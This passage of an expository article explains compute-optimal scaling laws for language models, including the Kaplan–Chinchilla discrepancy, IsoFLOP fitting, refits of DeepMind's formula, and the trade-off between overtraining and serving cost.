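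*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that generate text by refining many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. The exponents are again close to equal, at 0.51 and 0.49, but the ratio of tokens to parameters is different. For the compute budget used to train LLaDA, an existing model, the best split is 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, or 80 tokens per parameter. LLaDA's developers had used 8 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens.

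The best ratio of tokens to parameters can also be far below 20. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) covers networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, somewhat like neurons. At 10^20 FLOP, the best split was 2.4 billion parameters and 7.1 billion tokens, or about three tokens per parameter. The fit behind this estimate predicted a loss of 2.74 for a run ten times larger than any used to make the fit, and the measured loss was 2.76.

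Growing model size and data equally isn't the best split for every kind of data. In *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained models on molecules written as strings of characters. They fitted the same formula for five ways of writing a molecule and got values of α from 0.017 to 0.059 and of β from 0.20 to 0.52. With these values, the derived exponents imply that the best model size grows as C^0.86 to C^0.97, so nearly all of a larger budget should go into parameters. These exponents are less certain than the ones for text, because the largest model had 650 million parameters and no training set exceeded 3 billion tokens. Still, they give a developer working with a new kind of data reason to run its own experiments instead of copying DeepMind's ratio.

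### How developers size a model today

The IsoFLOP method is probably the most popular of the three. Czech and colleagues list Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft, Amazon and Waymo among its users, and say it appeals because it is simple and only requires fitting parabolas and straight lines.

A team first fixes whatever could change the answer, such as the training data mix, the vocabulary, the network design, and the rules for setting the learning rate at each scale. It then trains a range of model sizes at each of several small budgets, giving every model C/(6N) tokens. For each budget, it plots loss against model size and finds the lowest point of the curve. Finally, it fits a power law through those points and extends it to the full budget.

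Teams often extrapolate far beyond their test runs, but small errors in the exponent waste little compute. Suppose a team extends its line to a budget 3,800 times larger than that of its biggest test. If the exponent for model size is wrong by 0.02, the final model will be about 18 percent too large or too small, which by the published formula wastes less than 1 percent of the compute. An error of 0.23, the difference between Kaplan's 0.73 and Hoffmann's 0.50, would make the model almost seven times too large and waste nearly two thirds of the compute.

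**Llama 3.1 405B** is the best-documented example from a large company. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports test runs with budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and models from 40 million to 16 billion parameters. The optimal number of training tokens grew as C^0.53, where C is the compute budget. Extrapolated to the full budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times the largest test, the fit gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Loss changed little near the optimum, so Meta adjusted the numbers slightly and trained a 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 tokens per parameter, nearly double DeepMind's ratio.

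The printed exponent, 0.53, has too few digits to reproduce the calculation. With it, Meta's formula gives only about 10.5 trillion tokens. Czech and colleagues read the individual points off Meta's chart, repeated the fit and got 0.537, which gives about 16 trillion.

Czech and colleagues also argue that the method led Meta to the wrong split, and that Llama should have been a larger model trained on less text. When they fitted the full loss formula to the same points, they found that Meta's parabolas had overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 percent. They estimate that this wasted 6.5 percent of the compute, which is plausible because Chinchilla's constants give about 7 percent for an error of that size. They put the cost at $1.4 million, but at their price of $2 per chip-hour and the 30.84 million hours reported for the model, the wasted compute would cost about $4 million.

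The parabolas can mislead in two ways:

- **The true curve is lopsided.** Unless α and β are equal, the loss rises faster on one side of the minimum than on the other, and a parabola can't reproduce that. The resulting error is small for text. With Chinchilla's constants, the predicted number of tokens is at most about 5 percent too low, even when the tested sizes range from a sixteenth to 16 times the best one.
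- **The tested sizes are off-center.** A team has to guess where the minimum will be before it trains anything. If most of the models turn out to be on one side, the parabola's lowest point shifts. If the guesses get worse as the budgets grow, the exponent is wrong too, and the error increases with every step of the extrapolation.

Off-center tests seem to be the main problem in Meta's data. After Czech and colleagues removed the badly centered curves and the ones too flat to have a clear minimum, the parabolas and the full formula gave almost the same answer. They still recommend fitting the full formula, by searching over only α and β and calculating the best E, A and B directly for each pair, which is easier than searching over all five numbers. Their estimate of Meta's error assumes that the formula still holds at 3,800 times the largest test, which nobody has checked.

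Meta also wanted to predict benchmark scores, but small models are often too weak for their own scores to be a useful guide. It first related compute to the probability a model gave to the correct answers. It then related that probability to the share of questions answered correctly, using its older Llama 2 models to fill in the upper part of the curve. For ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the forecast was slightly below the final model's score.

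**Delphi**, a 2026 family of models from the Marin community, is a more open example. Marin published the models from every stage, including those with the deliberately poor splits that an IsoFLOP curve needs. One of these, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, has 6.7 billion parameters but trained on only 7 billion tokens. The small runs started at 3 × 10^18 FLOP. The largest model used 10^23 FLOP, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, or 24 tokens per parameter, which is close to DeepMind's ratio.

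Before training its largest model, Marin registered a forecast of the model's loss, made with 300 times less compute than the run. The actual loss was within 0.2 percent of the forecast. Anyone can repeat the fit from the published models, which isn't possible for OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast. The result shows that developers can predict the loss of a large run very accurately, but it doesn't show that 25 billion parameters was the best size. By Chinchilla's formula, a model 1.7 times too large would have a loss only about 0.2 percent above the minimum. To establish the best size, Marin would have had to train other sizes at the same budget.

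## Why did the first two answers disagree, and which estimates hold up?

Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 for model size was too high. His team studied small models, left some of each model's parameters out of the count, and trained the smallest models with unsuitable settings. Researchers who corrected these problems got close to Chinchilla's 0.50. Others corrected the fit behind the Chinchilla formula, which now agrees with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. For text, the finding that model size and data should grow at about the same rate has held up well. The best ratio of tokens to parameters at the largest budgets is still uncertain, possibly by a factor of ten.

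The modest gap between the two exponents leads to very different model sizes at large compute budgets. For the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 820 billion.

### The missing parameters

Leaving embeddings out of N matters mainly in small models. The embedding table grows in proportion to the network's width, while the other parameters grow roughly with the cube of the width if depth increases in proportion. Doubling the width therefore doubles the table and multiplies the other parameters by about eight. In a tiny model, where the table makes up most of the total, Kaplan's N can grow eightfold while the full parameter count little more than doubles.

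Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked out what this does to the exponent. Using the sizes of the Chinchilla models, they fitted

total parameters = N_K + 47,491 × N_K^(1/3),

where N_K is the count without embeddings. The two parts are equal at about 10 million. Far below that, the total grows only as the cube root of N_K, so the size term in the loss formula falls as N_K^(−α/3) instead of N_K^(−α). With α/3 in place of α, and constants from a later refit of the Chinchilla formula, the exponent for the best size becomes

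β/(α/3 + β) = 0.366/(0.116 + 0.366) = 0.76.

The full count gives 0.51. Many of Kaplan's models were small enough to be in the distorted range. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 model sizes spanning Kaplan's range, counted parameters as Kaplan did, and fitted a power law. They got 0.74 with the published constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. Kaplan could therefore have measured something near 0.73 even if the Chinchilla formula were exactly right.

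The simulation also explains most of the disagreement about how quickly loss falls with compute. Pearce and Song fitted a formula without irreducible loss to the artificial curves, as Kaplan had done with real ones, and got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069. That is closer to Kaplan's 0.057, before his adjustment for batch size, than to the 0.155 to 0.178 that the Chinchilla formula gives for the part of the loss above E, the irreducible loss.

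Pearce and Song then trained five real models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. These models are very small, but *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* reports the same effect in networks of up to a billion parameters. In one set of runs, the exponent was 0.75 without counting the input and output vocabulary tables, 0.62 counting only the output table, and 0.56 counting both.

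### Warm-up and tuning

Tomer Porian and colleagues studied the same question experimentally in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. In more than 900 training runs, they reproduced Kaplan's result, then corrected one thing at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on OpenWebText2, which resembles Kaplan's data, and on the much larger RefinedWeb.

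They started from 0.88, the exponent Kaplan had measured directly. Kaplan then got 0.73 by estimating how much compute the runs would have needed with smaller batches.

| Set-up | Exponent for size, RefinedWeb | Exponent for size, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
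| Shorter warm-up | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuned settings, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

The last layer of a language model turns its final list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan did not count this layer or the embeddings, although the last layer requires arithmetic, unlike an embedding lookup. On RefinedWeb, counting the last layer closes 38 percent of the gap between the first and last rows.

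Warm-up is the start of a training run, when the learning rate rises gradually to its full value. Kaplan used a warm-up of 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. For many of the small models, that was longer than the best length for the entire run, so they needed extra data just to finish warming up. As a result, the estimated best model size was too small at small budgets and grew too steeply with compute. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warm-up tokens as it had parameters, which closed another 31 percent of the gap.

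The remaining 31 percent came from tuning. With Kaplan's fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens, the best small models got only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size and learning rate separately for each model size. They also had to change how long the optimizer averages over past updates, because the usual setting worked badly with small batches. On OpenWebText2, the three corrections account for 48, 28 and 25 percent of the gap. The shares depend partly on the order of the corrections.

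Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected Kaplan's learning rate schedule instead. The rate was set to decay over 131 billion tokens, but the best runs at these budgets used fewer than 10 billion, so it had hardly fallen when they ended. Matching the decay to each run lowered the loss, and the benefit grew with compute. But it moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the last set-up in the table reached 0.50 without any decay. Pearce and Song also found that the schedule made little difference. Researchers can therefore use a single run at a constant learning rate to get results for several budgets. Porian's experiments with separate decay schedules took almost twice as much compute.

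The two explanations differ on how much of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 comes from the way parameters are counted. Pearce and Song attribute nearly all of it to counting, but they did not study warm-up. Porian and colleagues came close to 0.73 when they kept the tuned settings but restored both Kaplan's counting method and his long warm-up, which suggests that warm-up explains part of the gap. Their evidence on this point is stronger because they changed the warm-up in real models.

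The final fit still comes from small budgets, no larger than 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP for the main fits. The team also tuned its settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favored that ratio, although its own checks suggest the effect was small. The final fit gives a model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's when extended to Chinchilla's budget, which is about 23,000 times larger than the largest budget in the main fits.

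### Repairing the Chinchilla formula

The Chinchilla paper's own methods also gave different answers. Two of them put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at roughly 70 billion parameters, but the loss formula with its published constants gives 32 billion. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) traced the discrepancy to how DeepMind had fitted and reported the formula.

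They did not have the original measurements, so they recovered them from a chart in the paper. Each dot was a training run. Its position showed model size and compute, and its color showed the loss. Because the chart was a vector graphic, software could read the coordinates and color of every dot. The color scale had only 256 shades, which limited the accuracy of each loss to about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs, then dropped five with unusually high losses, all of which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter.

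Some of the error came from rounding. The paper gives β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file has 0.2849. For a run on 100 billion tokens, using the rounded value raises the data term by 13 percent and the predicted loss by about 0.04.

DeepMind's team had also averaged the fitting error over its runs instead of adding it up. This made the error values so small that the software stopped searching for the best constants before it found them. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this.

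The same fault explains the paper's narrow confidence intervals. DeepMind estimated the uncertainty by refitting the formula to many random samples of its runs. Each search stopped near its starting point, so the answers barely varied, and DeepMind reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the size exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues got an 80 percent interval about 50 times as wide. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 runs to justify its interval.

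The refitted formula is

**L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366**

with a standard error of about 0.02 on each exponent. Applying the rule for the best split to Gopher's budget gives:

| Constants | α | β | Exponent for size | Best model | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 32 billion | 93 |
| Published, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 0.46 | 40 billion | 59 |
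| Refitted | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 0.51 | 72 billion | 18 |

Rounding had lowered the answer from 40 billion parameters to 32 billion. The unfinished search caused the larger difference, between 40 billion and 72 billion. With the correct fit, all three of DeepMind's methods agree on about 20 tokens per parameter. Under the refit, a model of Gopher's size would have wasted about 47 percent of the budget, compared with roughly 70 percent under the published constants.

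The ratio also holds despite uncertainty about the size of DeepMind's models. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper don't match the dimensions it lists for the same models. A standard formula gives counts 4 to 15 percent lower. The team repeated the refit with three versions of the counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

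The refit is much less certain at today's compute budgets. Besiroglu and colleagues find that for 10^26 FLOP or more, the data are consistent with a best ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 10^26 FLOP, that range runs from a model of 2 trillion parameters down to one of 650 billion. By the refitted formula, a developer that chose 20 tokens per parameter would waste about 20 percent of its compute if the best ratio were 4, and about 4 percent if it were 40.

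### Data quality and the training recipe

A perfect fit to DeepMind's runs would still describe only DeepMind's text and methods. In 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek fitted its own scaling laws for its DeepSeek LLM model and concluded that better data favors larger models with fewer tokens per parameter. According to Porian and colleagues, DeepSeek found a size exponent close to Chinchilla's on its main dataset but 0.578 on OpenWebText2, which it considered higher in quality. At 0.578, the best number of tokens per parameter falls by 30 percent for every tenfold increase in compute. This would happen if the data term in the loss formula fell faster on better text, making β larger relative to α.

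Porian and colleagues doubt that quality is the reason. They got an exponent of only 0.518 on OpenWebText2, and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, because the collection has only about 30 billion tokens. DeepSeek's results are therefore good evidence that the best split depends on the data, but weaker evidence that it depends on the data's quality.

Researchers also disagree about how training methods affect the best ratio. The developers of MiniCPM, a family of small models, found a higher ratio than Chinchilla's and attributed the difference to improvements in model design since 2022. Porian and colleagues used most of the same improvements and still came close to Chinchilla. But their experiments also showed that the training recipe affects the measured optimum. Changing only the warm-up lowered the exponent by about 0.1, because poor settings harm some model sizes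 more than others. A developer that changes its data or recipe should therefore measure the ratio again.

### A formula that links size and data

The Chinchilla formula adds separate terms for size and data, so it assumes that extra text lowers the loss of a small model by as much as that of a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, dropped this assumption by adding one exponent, k:

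**L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k**

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. When k is less than 1, extra data helps a large model more than a small one. The Meta team fitted the general formula to 404 runs from an earlier project called Farseer and to a smaller set of its own runs. On both sets, k came out between 0.31 and 0.45.

The Chinchilla formula was accurate in the middle of the tested range, but it made larger errors for big models trained on little data and small models trained on a lot. Skaling removed most of these errors. For the largest model sizes in the Farseer data, which the team had held out of the fit, the average error in predicted loss fell from 1.5 to 0.5 percent. It fell from 5.2 to 0.7 percent for three of Meta's own runs well beyond the fitted range, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent for seven Farseer runs that were both larger and longer than the rest.

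The new exponent, k, doesn't change the rule for the best split, because the sum in brackets and its kth power are lowest at the same model size. But including k changes the fitted values of A, B, α and β, which changes the recommended split. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the estimated training compute for GPT-4, the standard formula fitted to Farseer gives about 380 tokens per parameter, or a model of 94 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. Skaling gives between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter. At 30, the model would have 330 billion parameters and be trained on 10 trillion tokens.

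Some of the evidence for the lower ratio doesn't depend on either formula. Videau and colleagues used the Farseer runs to estimate directly how much the loss would fall with slightly more parameters or slightly more data, and looked for the points where the two effects were equal. The best ratio fell as budgets grew, about as quickly as Skaling predicted, whereas the standard formula predicted a slight rise.

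The figures for 2 × 10^25 FLOP still rest on a very long extrapolation. The paper describes that budget as one order of magnitude beyond the data, but the largest run in the main Farseer set used 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP, almost 5,000 times less. None of the seven larger runs held out for testing can have used more than about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. Tracing the reported trends back to the edge of the main data gives roughly 300 tokens per parameter with one formula and 50 to 100 with the other. Extrapolation then makes that gap several times larger.

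The falling ratio does not appear in all the data, either. On Meta's own runs, Skaling implies that tokens per parameter should rise with compute. Videau and colleagues conclude that the direction depends on the data and the type of model, and warn that the training recipe can shift it too. On DeepMind's runs, k is about 0.77, and Skaling is hardly more accurate than the standard formula.

The figure of 380 therefore reflects Farseer's runs more than the Chinchilla formula in general. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to DeepMind's runs, the standard formula gives about 17 tokens per parameter at the same budget. Fitting the same formula to different runs can change the answer by a factor of more than 20.

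### Common fitting errors

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that readers often can't check the results. Forty-five of the papers fitted a formula, but only 28 described how, and only 19 came with analysis code. Fifteen didn't explain how they counted parameters or compute.

Some errors in counting parameters distort the scaling law much more than others. Schaeffer and colleagues altered the sizes of the Chinchilla models and refitted the formula. Multiplying every size by the same number changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters, but the ratio stayed steady as compute grew. Subtracting 40 million parameters from every model, which shrinks the smallest ones by the largest proportion, cut α to about 0.20. With β near 0.37, that would raise the size exponent from 0.51 to about 0.65. Kaplan and colleagues made the same kind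 of error when they left out embedding parameters.

The learning-rate schedule can also distort the results, especially when every model uses the same one. A warm-up that is too long, or a batch that is too large, raises the losses of short runs and distorts the low end of the curve. Half-finished runs have unusually high losses, so mixing them with finished ones can distort a fit to the loss itself, even when it barely changes the estimated best split of compute.

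**Scaling laws are often fitted to a narrow range of runs.** Most of the papers that reported a number used fewer than 50 data points for each fit, and one used only four. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained any model above 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no agreement on how far a scaling law can be trusted beyond the data it was fitted to. The choice of model sizes at each compute budget also matters. Czech and colleagues applied the parabola method to DeepMind's recovered runs and got a split that would have wasted 38 percent of Chinchilla's budget, judged by a fit of the full formula. The figure fell to 12.5 percent after they removed the poorly centered and nearly flat curves.

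The result also depends on the fitting objective, the measure of error that the search minimizes. DeepMind compared the logarithms of predicted and measured losses, while Czech and colleagues minimized squared errors in the loss itself. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) say in *Ambiguous Fits* that the logarithmic version extrapolated better in their experience, but they don't report a systematic test.

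Mlodozeniec and Frei also show that a good fit does not guarantee a reliable forecast. They took four published sets of runs, including those for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and Delphi, and fitted the five-constant formula by the usual method. They looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, the fits disagreed by factors of 14 to 146 about the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of that spread came from incomplete searches, since the usual method left the fitting error 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. A better search would not remove all of it, since in an artificial example two fits within 1 percent of the lowest possible error still disagreed by a factor of 75.

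A single forecast can be right, as Marin's was for Delphi at about 300 times the compute of its test runs. But a team that publishes only its best fit doesn't show how many other predictions are consistent with its data. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the full range of predictions from all nearly optimal fits. Their method can compute a guaranteed range within minutes for a formula with three constants, but the five-constant Chinchilla formula still requires too much computation at the precision they need.

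## What changes when the cost of running the model counts?

A developer that expects many users can reduce total compute by training a smaller model on more data than the compute-optimal split would use. The extra training happens once, while the smaller model saves compute on every token it processes afterwards. Developers of small open-weight models, which anyone can download, now often train on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter instead of the compute-optimal 20. Loss has stayed predictable up to several hundred tokens per parameter, but models trained far past the compute-optimal ratio can lose more of their abilities than other models when developers train them further.

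### Minimizing training and serving together

The Chinchilla rule takes a training budget and finds the lowest loss. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the problem around. They fixed the loss and looked for the model that reaches it with the least compute over its lifetime. Serving a token takes only the forward pass, or 2N FLOP. If S is the number of tokens the model will process for users, counting both prompts and answers, the developer has to minimize

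**6ND + 2NS, subject to E + A/N^α + B/D^β = target loss.**

To find the minimum, consider a small change. Training on 1 percent more tokens adds 1 percent to 6ND and lowers the data term. The model can then shrink until the size term has risen by the same amount, which saves compute in both training and serving. At the best split the cost and the saving are equal, so

**α × size term = β × data term × (1 + S/(3D)).**

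With no users, S is zero and the equation reduces to the earlier rule for the best split. When S is three times D, serving takes as much compute as training, and the left side should be twice β × data term. Sardana and colleagues proved that the equations have no general algebraic solution for N, so they solved them numerically.

By their calculation, a developer that wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens can use 28 percent less total compute by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data. The exact percentages are doubtful because the team used DeepMind's original constants. Those constants give the 70-billion-parameter model in the comparison 4.3 trillion training tokens, three times as many as Chinchilla was trained on.

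### Replacing Chinchilla with a model half its size

The constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted give a better worked example. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they predict

L = 1.817 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974.

Halving the model raises the size term to 0.1037. To keep the same loss, the data term has to fall to 0.0530, which takes

D = (2085/0.0530)^(1/0.3658) = 3.6 trillion tokens.

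Training the smaller model takes 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 5.9 × 10^23, or 30 percent more. Each served token then takes 7 × 10^10 FLOP less, so the developer recovers the extra compute after

1.8 × 10^23 / (7 × 10^10) = 2.5 trillion served tokens.

That is about 9 billion requests at 285 tokens each, the average Sardana and colleagues took from a large set of chatbot conversations.

All the models in this table have the same predicted loss. The last four columns give compute in units of 10^23 FLOP.

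| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training only | With 1 trillion served | With 10 trillion served | With 100 trillion served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 20 | 146 |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 42 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 16 | 106 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 15 | 78 |
| 25 billion | 7.8 trillion | 312 | 11.7 | 12.2 | 17 | 62 |
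| 20 billion | 16.2 trillion | 810 | 19.5 | 19.9 | 23 | 59 |

The number of training tokens rises steeply towards the bottom of the table. Below about 11 billion parameters, the size term alone would exceed the target, so by this formula no amount of data would be enough.

### Does loss keep falling?

The lower rows depend on ratios that DeepMind hardly tested, since few of its runs went beyond 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues therefore trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter without repeating any text. As the ratio rose, loss kept falling at every model size, and the average score on a large set of benchmarks improved.

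Only the 150-million-parameter model went beyond 1,000 tokens per parameter, and its run at 10,000 used a batch six times as large as the other runs at that size. The single 6-billion-parameter model trained at 20 tokens per parameter. The results also don't rule out a minimum model size for reaching a given loss, because a small model's loss can keep falling forever without reaching the target. An earlier analysis had put that minimum at about 30 percent of the compute-optimal size.

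The extra tokens also helped less than the standard formula predicted when the team fitted it only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter. No set of constants fitted the long runs of the smallest model well. The bottom rows of the table above therefore probably understate how much data the smaller models would need.

Overtrained models can still be predictable if the fit includes some overtrained runs. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They assumed that α and β are equal and rewrote the loss formula in terms of compute and the ratio M = D/N:

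L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^−η)·C^−η, with η = α/2.

The part of the loss above E falls with the same exponent at any fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, so overtraining by a given factor raises that part by the same percentage at every scale. The team fitted the formula to five small models, four trained at 20 tokens per parameter and one at 320. It then predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter. The prediction was within 0.7 percent of the actual loss, although the final run used 300 times as much compute as the runs used for the fit.

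Gadre and colleagues also predicted benchmark results from the loss. Their forecast of the 1.4-billion-parameter model's average error rate on 17 tasks was off by 3.6 percent. Forecasts for single tasks were much less accurate. For a compute-optimal model with 6.9 billion parameters, the predicted error rate on HellaSwag was off by 26 to 82 percent, depending on the training data. None of these tests covered models after post-training.

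### How far developers go

Meta trained Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Training took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Chinchilla's. By the refitted formula, a model with 34 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute, and the smaller model uses less compute overall only after serving about 11 trillion tokens. These estimates are rough because Meta's data and methods differed from DeepMind's and the ratio of tokens to parameters is far outside the range of the fit. Meta also releases the model for others to run, so much of the saving goes to other companies.

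Llama 3 8B is no longer an extreme case. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives token counts for Llama 2 and Google's Gemma models. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo-2-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Where no exact parameter count is given, the ratios below use the size in the model's name.

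| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Gemma 7B (2024) | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 860 |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 890 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| OLMo-2-1B (2025) | 1 billion | 4 trillion | 4,000 |
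| Trinity Large (2026), active parameters | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1,300 |
| Trinity Large (2026), all parameters | 400 billion | 17 trillion | 43 |

Meta trained the two Llama 3 models on nearly the same amount of text, although one is about 50 times as large as the other. It apparently collected enough data for its largest model and used it for the small one too. Small models may therefore have high ratios of training text to parameters partly because sharing a dataset is convenient, and partly because developers took serving costs into account.

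For a sparse model such as Trinity Large, the ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on which parameters one counts. Training and serving compute depend only on the active parameters, but the loss also depends on the inactive ones. A ratio of 1,300 tokens per active parameter therefore doesn't mean that Trinity Large is as overtrained as a dense model with the same ratio.

Small models become even more attractive when a model can answer each question several times. Roberts and colleagues fixed the compute available per question, which gave smaller models more attempts, and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. With 2 × 10^9 FLOP for each token position, a model with 37 million parameters gets 27 attempts and one with 455 million gets two. After equal training compute, the small model solved 50 percent of the LAMBADA questions, and the larger one, the best of the compute-optimal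 models, solved 27 percent. This scoring assumes that someone can recognize the right answer among the attempts, which is easy for some coding problems but hard for most other requests. The comparison is also limited to models with fewer than a billion parameters.

### Overtrained models can be harder to fine-tune

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, an effect that pretraining loss does not reveal. They took copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3 percent worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2 percent worse on standard benchmarks.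 It performed at the level of the version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

The decline began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. The team saw no decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, so larger models may still decline with more training.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. At first, the benefit of more pretraining outweighs the added damage, but eventually the damage grows faster than the model improves. A lower learning rate in fine-tuning reduces the damage, though the model may then learn less of the new task.

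Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the problem more to the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining than to the number of tokens. As the rate falls, a model settles into a sharper minimum, where small changes to its parameters raise the loss more. In SmolLM3-3B, which trained at a constant rate for most of its run, this sensitivity stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose quickly, and forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is a correlation. The number of tokens probably matters too, because Springer's small models became more sensitive with longer training even though the learning rate fell to zero in every run.

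Keeping the learning rate constant seems to help. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 2 trillion tokens with several learning rate schedules. The constant-rate model had the highest loss after pretraining but scored 0.7 points above the next best after fine-tuning. The team did not compare different amounts of data at this model size, so the result doesn't show that a constant rate prevents the decline Springer found.

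Watts and colleagues, some of whom worked on Springer's paper, tried an optimizer that looks for flatter minima. It takes about twice as much compute per update, so they used it only for a final 50 billion tokens of training on OLMo-2-1B. Compared with the usual optimizer, it reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31 percent. It also reduced the loss of ability from compressing the parameters to 4 bits each, a common way to make serving cheaper, by 40 percent.

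The fine-tuning problem is therefore a reason to adjust the training recipe, but only a weak reason to return to 20 tokens per parameter. When Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned their models, the best ratio of tokens to parameters fell somewhat but stayed well above Chinchilla's. The evidence comes mostly from models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, and much of it from far smaller ones.

### Costs that FLOP leave out

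An arithmetic operation usually costs more when serving a model than when training it. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip reads the parameters from memory for each token, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Sardana and colleagues assume 50 percent utilization for training and for reading prompts, but only 1 percent for generating text. Although they also assume that serving uses cheaper chips and faster 8-bit arithmetic, an operation in text generation costs about 18 times as much as one in training at their prices.

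Minimizing dollars instead of FLOP favors a much smaller model trained on more tokens. For a model that matches the quality of the 30-billion-parameter model and serves 5 trillion tokens, minimizing FLOP gives 16.4 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Minimizing dollars gives 8.6 billion parameters and 12.1 trillion training tokens, and cuts the total cost from $10.8 million to $4.5 million. In the Chinchilla example, the same prices would lower the break-even point from 2.5 trillion served tokens to about 180 billion. But the result depends heavily on utilization, which rises when a chip serves many users at once. At 10 percent utilization, the break-even point would be about 1.7 trillion served tokens.

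Serving efficiency also changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of its chips had grown 2.6-fold. A forecast of serving capacity based only on FLOP would have been too low by a factor of 1.8.

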